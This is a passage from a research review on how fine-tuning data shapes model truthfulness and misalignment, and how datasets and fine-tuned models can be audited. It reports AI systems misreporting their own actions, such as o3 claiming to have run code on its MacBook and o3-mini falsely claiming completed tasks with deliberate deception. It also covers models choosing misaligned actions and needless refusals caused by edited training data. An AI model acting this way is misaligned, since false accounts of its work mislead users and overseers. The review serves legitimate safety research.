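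Slocum and colleagues used LoRA for this training, so an adapter doesn't by itself prevent deep belief. Their experiment differs from the single-fact experiment mainly in its data, which was 40,000 documents for one fact instead of answers to 120 questions. But Slocum and colleagues didn't test for misalignment, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test synthetic documents, full fine-tuning or models outside the Qwen and Gemma families. Researchers could test the cause more cleanly by using documents to make one model believe a falsehood, leaving another unconvinced, and then training both on the same confident answers.

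### Facts the model can neither confirm nor deny

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped eight of their 20 candidate facts because the model didn't already favour the truth before fine-tuning. All eight were events after its knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. The researchers explain that the model has no belief about such facts to overturn, so they can't be used to test whether contradiction causes misalignment. But these are the facts developers most often need to add, and they are the closest in this work to the unfamiliar examples that Gekhman and colleagues studied.

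The model wasn't neutral about the dropped facts either. If it had no view, the probe should rank the true outcome above the false one about half the time, for an AUROC of 0.5. All the dropped facts scored 0.4 or less, so the model leaned towards the false outcome. Slocum and colleagues similarly noticed that, because news is often surprising, an invented version in which the event never happened can seem more plausible to a model than what really happened. A true update about a recent event can therefore contradict a model's expectations even when it contradicts nothing the model has learned.

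Probes can also give a definite score to a claim that a model has no way to check. In the forum post, the false claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 scored 0.94 in the smaller Llama model and 0.85 in the larger one before either had been trained on it. A high score may mean only that the claim sounds plausible.

Models seem to adopt implanted beliefs of this kind easily. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes detected most of the implausible falsehoods, but none of the invented events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. If misalignment arises because the model still disbelieves what it is taught, training on facts like these should cause little of it.

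They could still change how often a model answers. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the original model declined to answer about half the questions on events after its cutoff, often on the grounds that they were too recent. After training on invented versions of those events, it declined 20%. Some drop was intended, since the questions were about the events used in training. Slocum and colleagues didn't report whether the model also became more likely to answer questions about other recent events, which it hadn't been trained on.

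## What do models infer about the speaker from claims they cannot check?

A claim can reveal something about the person who makes it even if nobody can check whether it is true. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to training. On this account, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. This extends the character account of emergent misalignment to harmless data. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

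In the notation of probability, for a prompt x and an answer y,

P(speaker | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, speaker) × P(speaker)

Suppose a training example answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", which the model can't confirm. The speaker could be an expert who knows the answer, a bluffer who always guesses, or a careful person who doesn't know either and guesses only one time in ten. If the three start out equally likely, and the bluffer and the careful person choose their guesses with the same probabilities the model would, then after this answer the expert and the bluffer each have a probability of about 48% and the careful person about 5%. The model can't tell the expert from the bluffer, however many such examples it sees, because it doesn't know the correct answers.

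Both characters would name a place for the next obscure town, so the model learns to do that either way. But a bluffer is probably unreliable in other ways, so it could matter a lot which of them the Assistant comes to resemble. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply this formula, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Truthfulness that carries over between topics

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran an early test, reported in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful sources on the web resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, so a model can learn a general "truthful persona" from them. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 80% of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 164 questions, which concerned unrelated facts. They also tested it on another benchmark, BigBench,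 using 83 questions about misconceptions. An automated judge scored the TruthfulQA answers, and the researchers scored the BigBench answers themselves.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, BigBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74% | 59% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 10% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary quiz questions) | 24% | 45% |
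| MS MARCO (ordinary search questions) | 38% | 49% |

The two ordinary datasets were controls for the effect of practice at answering questions, and neither made the model more truthful. So training on correct answers doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. The questions may need to be ones that truthful and untruthful people answer differently.

The gain on BigBench is less impressive. At 5 points, it is well within the margin of error of about 10, although the 23-point loss after training on false answers is outside it. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of its questions have a false premise.

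Joshi and colleagues then trained a tiny network from scratch on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so an agent might write 5 or 1 as the result of the same operation on 3 and 2. When some agents were truthful about every operator and one was truthful about none, the network correctly predicted that a truthful agent would also be truthful about an operator it had never seen that agent use. When each agent was truthful about a different pair of operators, the network failed to predict this. A network can apparently learn reliability as a general trait only if sources in its data that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others.

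These experiments used popular misconceptions, which the model had probably seen alongside the truth during pretraining. In the arithmetic network, linear probes found both the true and the false answer in the activations, so the persona only had to determine which one the model gave. When a fact is unfamiliar, the model has no true answer to select, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly excluded fabrication from their hypothesis.

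Later work found that this kind of transfer is fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models showed a trait, such as giving unsafe advice, in the subject they were trained on and in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the results from different model families, sizes and training settings fell close to one straight line on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With full fine-tuning, changing the usual settings therefore couldn't reduce how much the trait spread to other subjects without also reducing what the model learned in the original one.

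### Trusting a source that was right before

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing claims that a model can't check. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about each alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen), and definitions with the second never did.
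2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, again with one string or the other, but no questions or answers about them.

All the new definitions in the second stage were correct, and the model had no way to check them, yet it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition contained the reliable string. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions. Training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well but made more use of those with the reliable string.

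In another version, one string usually came with true definitions and the other with false ones. When this pattern held 95% of the time, the model relied more on a false definition from the usually reliable source than on a true one from the usually unreliable source, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definition. A model could therefore learn falsehoods from a source with a good record, even when its other training data contradict them.

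The model may not have been judging a speaker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier, which presumably has no notion of one. They favor the explanation that the first stage leaves the network in a state where a training step on a reliable-looking definition also improves its answers to related questions. When they measured the directions of these updates, they agreed more for the reliable string. But neither account fits their finding that definitions with a completely new string worked better than those with the reliable one when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

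The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size, which suggests it could be larger in current models. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and left realistic training text to future work.

Much of the later research instead gives models information about the source in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows that the second failure can be severe. Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer to a four-option question even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, which is chance, or 0%. They moved more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Models may be just as poor at using what they learn in training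 about a source's reliability, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Stories and documents about AI

Fiction can change how the Assistant behaves, even though it makes no claim to truth. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories with two contrasting types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, characters of one type mentioned bees and those of the other mentioned crows, so the researchers could trace which type had influenced the Assistant. Characters that resembled the Assistant had the most influence. When a system prompt made the Assistant sarcastic, the sarcastic characters had the most influence instead.

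Descriptions of AI systems are a more direct case, because a model can apply them to itself. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

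In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such descriptions on a larger scale by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. These scenarios were divided into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered only one of them.

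| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on invented accounts of well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on scenarios the accounts didn't cover. Accounts of badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to other scenarios. After all four models went through the same SFT and preference training, the one trained on accounts of good behaviour chose misaligned actions 9% of the time under a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. If models simply copied the behaviour described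 in their training data, it would have done worse. The test only required choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

### Training a model to voice or deny feelings

Neither a language model nor its developers can easily check a claim that the model has feelings. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and measured what else changed. The models answered questions such as "Do you fear death?", and the original model scored how human-like each answer was. Reinforcement learning with LoRA then rewarded high scores.

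Each model's control started from the same adapter weights but received the opposite reward, so it learned to deny having feelings. With five random seeds per model, there were 50 training runs. The table shows the score of the model that voiced feelings minus its control's score, in percentage points. The last two columns come from BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions lack the information needed to answer them.

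| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ, information missing | BBQ, information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.89 | −1.62 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | −0.82 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.56 | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.40 | −3.58 | +0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 | −0.87 | +0.48 |

The models that voiced feelings were slightly less truthful in every case and slightly more willing to fill in missing information. Perhaps training them to talk like people also made them guess and repeat myths like people, but the experiment didn't test this.

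The differences are small, and the twins weren't perfectly matched. For most models, Ishikawa and colleagues deliberately chose a version of the feeling model that had moved further from the original than its twin had, which alone could lower its scores. That mismatch can't explain the result for Qwen3-0.6B, where the feeling model had moved less than its twin and still showed the largest drop on TruthfulQA. The main comparison is between the twins, so it doesn't show whether voicing feelings reduced truthfulness or denying them protected it.

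### Does trained denial make a model dishonest?

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often existing models deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each three-turn conversation, the model named a creative-writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described the experience in a survey.

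Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first turns and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the surveys. Those that denied preferences in the first turn later denied experiences 52–63% of the time, compared with 10–16% for the rest. Denial rates varied widely by company. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied 82–95% of the time in both turns, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 5% in the first turn to 85% in the survey.

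Another language model assigned the labels, and a reply that called the question uncertain could count as a denial. The survey's introduction also cited research on introspection in language models, and this may have encouraged some models to report experiences. DeTure takes the differences between companies as a sign that denial reflects company policy. That is plausible, but conversations alone can't establish how a model was trained.

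DeTure also argues that a model trained to misreport its own states will become less honest in general. DeTure infers this from research on emergent misalignment, including Hu and colleagues' finding that a small share of bad answers can make a model less honest. But denying experience is comparable to giving bad answers only if the denial is false, or at least if the model represents it as false.

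The evidence is mixed on whether models represent their own denials of sentience as true. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, asked small open models many questions about their own sentience and checked the answers with several classifiers meant to detect untruthful statements. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no sign that the denials were untruthful. But Tangermann, in *If You Turn Down an AI’s Ability to Lie*, reports that a model became far more likely to claim self-awareness when researchers suppressed its ability to lie. Suppressing lying might reveal what the model represents as true, but it might also change how the model plays a character.

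Ishikawa and colleagues' results don't support DeTure's prediction, since the models trained to deny feelings did slightly better on TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular myths, and a model could avoid those while misreporting its own states. There seems to be no controlled test of whether training a model to deny experience makes its other self-reports less honest. DeTure suggests fine-tuning experiments of this kind as future work.

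### Claims of actions never performed

Models also make false claims about their own actions. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chowdhury and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have made a mistake copying a number from the screen by hand. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

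Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to pretraining text. Most of the characters in it are human, so the model sometimes simulates the Assistant as a literal human, who could own a laptop or a blazer. By the imitation argument, fine-tuning data may also contribute. If a programmer runs code and writes "I ran this and it printed 42", the run is a hidden fact, like the painter's country. A model that imitates the programmer learns to report a run that never happened. It may then treat its own claim as evidence and add consistent details, such as the make of the computer.

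o3-mini behaves similarly, sometimes claiming to have completed tasks beyond its ability, such as carrying out a long algorithm exactly as written. Halstead and Westover suspect a different cause, deliberative alignment, which is an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written policies before they answer. They report that the model's reasoning on such tasks often shows deliberate deception. By contrast, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each and told many self-serving falsehoods, but none stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. Halstead and Westover chose requests that tend to elicit deception, which may explain the difference.

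Reward could also be responsible. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached it.

The first three explanations involve training data and the last involves the reward, but all four are conjectures. Halstead and Westover list rival hypotheses and experiments to distinguish them. No published experiment seems to vary only whether the training answers report actions the model couldn't have taken. Researchers could run one by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same coding answers, with "I ran this and it printed 42" in one set and "This should print 42" in the other. They would then give both copies tasks without any tools and count each copy's claims of having run code, opened files or consulted a colleague.

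## How can a dataset be audited before training?

Before training, an auditor has to check which claims in the dataset go beyond what the model knows and what conduct the answers display. A dataset can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a set of accurate biographies may be full of facts the model can't recall, while a set of insecure code may contain few facts that are new to it. The auditor also has to repeat the first check for each model.

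### Testing claims one at a time

SliCK tests short questions with a single answer, but an ordinary training answer contains many claims. Becker and colleagues developed a method for such answers, called Recall Rewrite. The model that is about to be trained answers the test questions, and GPT-5 mini does everything else:

1. Split each training answer into single claims, and set aside those that need no recall, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt.
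2. Write five questions about each remaining claim.
3. Sample two answers to each question from the model.
4. Judge whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. Keep the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and at most two produced a contradicting one.
6. Rewrite the training answer without the rejected claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

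Requiring two supporting questions guards against a question whose wording gives the answer away, and allowing two contradicting ones accounts for vague questions with several correct answers.

One training answer correctly puts dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to the five questions about this claim were 27%, because the model confused the figure with dark matter's share of all mass and energy. None of the five questions produced a supporting answer and all five produced a contradicting one, so the claim failed both conditions and the rewriter deleted it.

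Another training answer includes the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year, and each produced at least one supporting answer. But three also produced an answer with the wrong city, one more than the rule allows, so the claim was rejected. Nine of the ten answers had the right year. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

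Some rejections therefore reflect the questions more than the model's knowledge. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite rejected, 4.8% had at least six supporting answers out of ten. Another 19.2% had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers counted as support.

The ten answers could also help distinguish claims the model disbelieves from claims that are unfamiliar to it. If the model gives the same wrong figure all ten times, that suggests it disbelieves the 85% claim. Becker and colleagues treat both cases as unknown, but they released the sampled answers, so other researchers could separate them.

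The GPT-5 mini calls cost $44 for 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents each. A million examples of similar length would cost roughly $13,000, plus the cost of sampling from the model itself. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful as a precise diagnostic than as a way to prepare all fine-tuning data.

### What happens when unknown claims are removed

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the edited data and compared it with standard SFT and three other ways of keeping training answers within the model's knowledge:

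- **FLAME**, from Lin and colleagues, replaces the human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own answers.
- **UNIT**, from Wu and colleagues (2025), deletes claims to which the model gives a low probability in context.
- **Evidence Rewrite**, their own variant of FLAME, checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims.

Each fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column follows from the two before it.

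| Method | Refusals | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | False claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims and about half of the true ones. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, standard SFT was already about 49% accurate, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. So about 12 points of the 20-point rise in accuracy come from declining to write about people the model knew little about, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the rest.

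Most of the refusals were justified. Recall Rewrite declined to describe 252 people. Standard SFT described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Refusals were less often justified on WildHalu, which covers 500 real subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite declined 55 of these, including eight on which standard SFT was mostly right. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which standard SFT made 21 claims, all correct.

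FLAME, which trains a base model on its own answers, didn't help, probably because those answers already contain fabrications that the model is then trained to repeat. Checking the answers against Wikipedia raised accuracy, but the model then made far fewer true claims. Both methods also discard facts in the human answer that the model has already learned but didn't include in its own.

UNIT did better than its rank in the table suggests. It raised accuracy by nine points with almost no loss of true claims and no extra refusals. Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT depends heavily on the 302 refusals that the rewriter added to the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, accuracy on biographies was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's, and the model made only 2,989 supported claims.

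Adding refusals isn't enough by itself, however. In the controlled comparison that varied only the share of known claims, every training set contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often on biographies. Results were similar on WildHalu, where that model refused 97 times and was 84.7% accurate. The model trained with half the claims known refused 45 times and was 78.7% accurate, and the one trained with none known refused 22 times and was 79.0% accurate.

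The added refusals also have side effects. In one test of questions about invented things, Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with standard SFT. But its precision score implies that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. The edited training data contained refusals of similar requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and seven of its 302 refusals replaced answers from which the editing had removed no claims. Kang and colleagues' results would predict this. A developer who edits a dataset to fit a model's knowledge therefore needs to check which requests the edited data refuses.

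Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the text unchanged and alter the loss instead. Each sentence has a risk score for how poorly supported it is, and it inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it directly depends on. For tokens in risky factual phrases, training adds a penalty proportional to

−log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for the training token. The penalty is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.9, so it discourages high confidence. It applies only if the model already prefers that token and would still prefer it after the intended reduction. It therefore can't stop a model from starting to learn an unfamiliar answer, though it can limit how confident the model becomes.

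Average scores on three factual tests rose modestly, by 0.5 points in Qwen3-4B, 2.8 in Qwen3-8B and 1.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three tests supplied documents or checked answers against a reference text, so they provide little evidence about fabrication from memory. The risk scores measure how well supported a claim is, not whether the model knows it.

### Content filters miss harmless falsehoods

The simplest way to check the conduct in a dataset is to have a classifier flag harmful answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried this on their single-fact datasets, such as the one with the false claim that Remain won the Brexit referendum. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and GPT-4o as a judge of harm.

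| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, most-flagged dataset | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 96% |
| Risky financial advice | 97% | 99% |
| Good medical advice | 18% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 49% | 0% |

Llama Guard flagged no answers in most of the false-fact datasets, although training on them could make a model misaligned. It also flagged almost half of the prudent financial advice, so it was partly responding to the topic.

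A false statement about a referendum contains nothing harmful, so the filters weren't exactly wrong to pass it. A fact-checker would catch it but would pass a true update that contradicts what the model learned. Becker and colleagues' claim test should flag both, because the model's answers would contradict the training claim in either case.

The claim test can't identify which wording of a falsehood will cause more misalignment, though. The instructed and immersive versions of each false fact assert the same claim, but the instructed version caused more misalignment. A simple word-counting classifier told the versions apart with 89% accuracy, but with only 60% accuracy on a fact it hadn't been trained on, where guessing would score 50%. It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

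### Projecting training data onto persona vectors

Persona vectors allow a developer to check how the model itself represents the answers. Chen and colleagues' method compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write their score, called the projection difference, as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the training answer, and y′ is the model's own answer before training. The activations for the two answers at one layer of the model are a(x, y) and a(x, y′). Suppose v is (1, 0), the training answer's activations are (2.8, 4), and those of the model's own answer are (1.1, 3). The difference is (1.7, 1), and its projection onto v is 1.7, so the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. If the two answers were much the same,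 the projection would be close to zero.

A developer can average the scores to compare datasets, or use them to rank individual examples and remove the worst. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the score as a way to catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

Kowal and colleagues tested the projection difference on four datasets in which half the answers were bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths with mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. The method worked well for medical advice and opinions, but was less reliable for maths, where a mistake looks little like the "evil" trait they were screening for. A faster version, which omits the model's own answer and uses only v · a(x, y), sometimes failed completely on the maths data. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds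 with the faster version and 142 seconds with the full one, compared with about 20 minutes for methods that compute gradients.

They also screened OpenAssistant, a real dataset of crowd-sourced conversations from which Becker and colleagues took their training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the fast version rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The result is encouraging, but the original harm was small, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

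Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected their wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports onto eight persona vectors. Within each subject, datasets with more wrong answers scored higher for dishonesty, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across subjects, however, the dishonesty score had almost no correlation with measured misalignment (0.05). The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. A developer could use the dishonesty score to tell which of two cooking datasets has more wrong answers, but couldn't use a single cut-off to predict misalignment in every subject.

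In the single-fact datasets, both false versions scored higher than matched true answers for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. They scored about the same as each other on these traits, even though the instructed version caused more misalignment. The instructed version did score higher for sycophancy on all seven facts tested, but its prompt told the model to assert a claim without qualification, so the vector may have measured that compliance rather than anything that causes misalignment. The researchers also noticed this difference only after comparing eight traits, so it needs testing on new data.

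Neither group screened answers that are true but unfamiliar to the model, such as "Hubbard County" as the location of Benedict. The hallucination vector might score that answer high because the model has no grounds for it, or low because it sounds as ordinary as the model's own guess. If such answers score low, a dataset could teach a model to fabricate even though the vector detects no hallucination in the data.

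### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to something a model does. The classic formula, an influence function, gives the influence of an example z on a behaviour φ as

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how training on z would change the weights, and ∇φ describes how a change in the weights would affect the behaviour. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the loss. An example has high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the behaviour more common.

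Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied this to Wang and colleagues' datasets of bad advice. They first fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on the advice, which made it misaligned, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions. A judge scored the answers, and the researchers used the scores to compute ∇φ. They then ranked the training examples by influence, removed some of them and fine-tuned the model again. These are the approximate results for bad career advice:

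| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a content filter | 45% |
| 20% rated least harmful by a content filter | 47% |

Some bad examples are therefore worse than others, and attribution detects differences that the content filter misses. But removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment in place, because the remaining examples were also bad advice. Attribution is more useful for choosing between examples than for making a bad dataset safe. Attribution scores from one model were of some use for filtering another model's data, but worked best on the model that produced them.

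In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) traced misalignment to individual words. They took a Llama model already fine-tuned on bad medical advice and scored each token in the training answers by how much the fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. Medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were common. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model and excluded the highest-scoring 40% of tokens from the loss, 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 8.6% after normal fine-tuning and 8.0% when they excluded a random 40%.

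This could mean that unwarranted confidence causes more of the misalignment than the medical content does. However, the high-scoring tokens also account for much of the loss, so leaving them out may teach the model less of the bad advice. In Qwen, leaving out these tokens worked equally well, but the words expressing certainty no longer clearly stood out once Masud and Parvez controlled for how surprising each word was to the model. A developer could reasonably look for overconfident wording in a dataset, but the evidence doesn't yet support using it as a measure of risk.

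All of this work starts from a model that already misbehaves. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) likewise compares the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of harmful answers from models trained on those examples. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test attribution because there is no behaviour to trace before fine-tuning. In the formula, φ has to be something the developer can measure, and a well-behaved model gives almost no misaligned answers from which to compute φ's gradient.

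Persona vectors partly avoid this problem. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence function, with a trait's vector in place of an observed behaviour. A developer can therefore compute it on the original model before any fine-tuning. But the developer still has to name the trait in advance, so the method can't find a problem nobody thought to look for.

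A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on part of the data, test it, and trace any bad behaviour back to the examples. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced roughly as much misalignment as the full dataset, but 1% did not. Their datasets contained only bad advice, so a dataset with only a few bad examples would probably need a much larger sample.

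## How can a fine-tuned model be audited for unintended habits?

Checking the data beforehand can suggest what a model might learn, but testing the trained model is necessary to find out what it did learn. A single score from one model is weak evidence of what the fine-tuning data taught it. If a fine-tuned model invents birthplaces for 30% of obscure people, it may have done the same before fine-tuning, or any training on short, confident answers might have taught it to.

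### The test plan

An auditor can separate these possibilities by giving the same questions to the original model, the fine-tuned model and a control model, which is fine-tuned on a dataset identical except for the property under suspicion. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original rules out habits it already had. Comparing it with the control rules out effects that any fine-tuning of that kind would have, such as shorter answers or weaker safety training. Comparing the control with the original shows how large those general effects are. In the chemistry-forum experiment, for example, even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment.

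For a dataset of false answers, the control is the same questions with true answers. It is harder to find a control for a dataset of unfamiliar facts, because the model doesn't already know the true answer to a question like "Where is Benedict?" The auditor can substitute similar questions that the model can answer, keeping the length, tone and number of refusals the same. Or they can keep the questions and replace the answers with "I don't know", which tests whether the confident answers teach the model to guess.

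Each set of questions reveals a different habit:

| Questions | What a bad answer shows | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the original model reliably knew | Factual forgetting | Needless abstention |
| Real facts the original model lacked | Fabrication | Appropriate abstention |
| Invented people, places and products | Fabrication | Appropriate abstention |
| Requests for long answers, checked claim by claim | False detail among true claims | Caution, possibly at the cost of true claims |
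| Conduct unrelated to the training data | Broad misalignment | Depends on the request |

The auditor has to choose the known facts before training, using the original model, and then ask that model the same questions again. Some of its correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and without a retest, the fine-tuned model's wrong answers to those questions would look like forgetting. Some of the known facts should be of the same kind as the training data, because Dang and colleagues found most of the damage there.

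The audit needs questions about both real facts and invented entities. Questions about an invented town are easy to score because nobody can guess a right answer, but a model may notice that the name is made up and still bluff about real places it has never heard of. It also helps to run these questions with and without an instruction to say "I don't know", because some models abstain only when told they may.

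### Why accuracy misses abstention

Accuracy counts a wrong answer and an abstention as the same thing. In a post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy the two are nearly equal, with o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

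Other scores make the opposite mistake and reward refusing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model answers 840 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 of them right. Fine-tuning then teaches it to decline half of the questions it would have answered, chosen at random:

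| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 240 | 120 |
| Declined | 160 | 580 |
| Right, of those it answered | 71% | 71% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 17% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 36 | 18 |

The hallucination rate falls by more than two thirds, but the model has not learned which questions it can answer correctly. When it answers, it is wrong just as often as before, and it gives half as many correct answers. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones reveals the loss here, but a model that is usually wrong can improve this score too by declining at random. A model with 300 right answers and 500 wrong ones would go from −20 to −10 by declining half of those questions.

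Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately for each set of questions avoids the problem. A model that has learned to detect gaps in its knowledge should decline more of the unfamiliar questions and hardly any more of the known ones, whereas the model in the example would decline more of both.

### How many answers are enough?

Bad behavior is often rare, so small tests can easily miss it. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers 4% of the time and the control model 1%. If each answers 100 questions, the control will give at least as many misaligned answers as the fine-tuned model about 12% of the time. A model that gives no misaligned answers to 100 questions could still have a true rate of 3%.

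To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.04 and 0.01 this comes to 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420.

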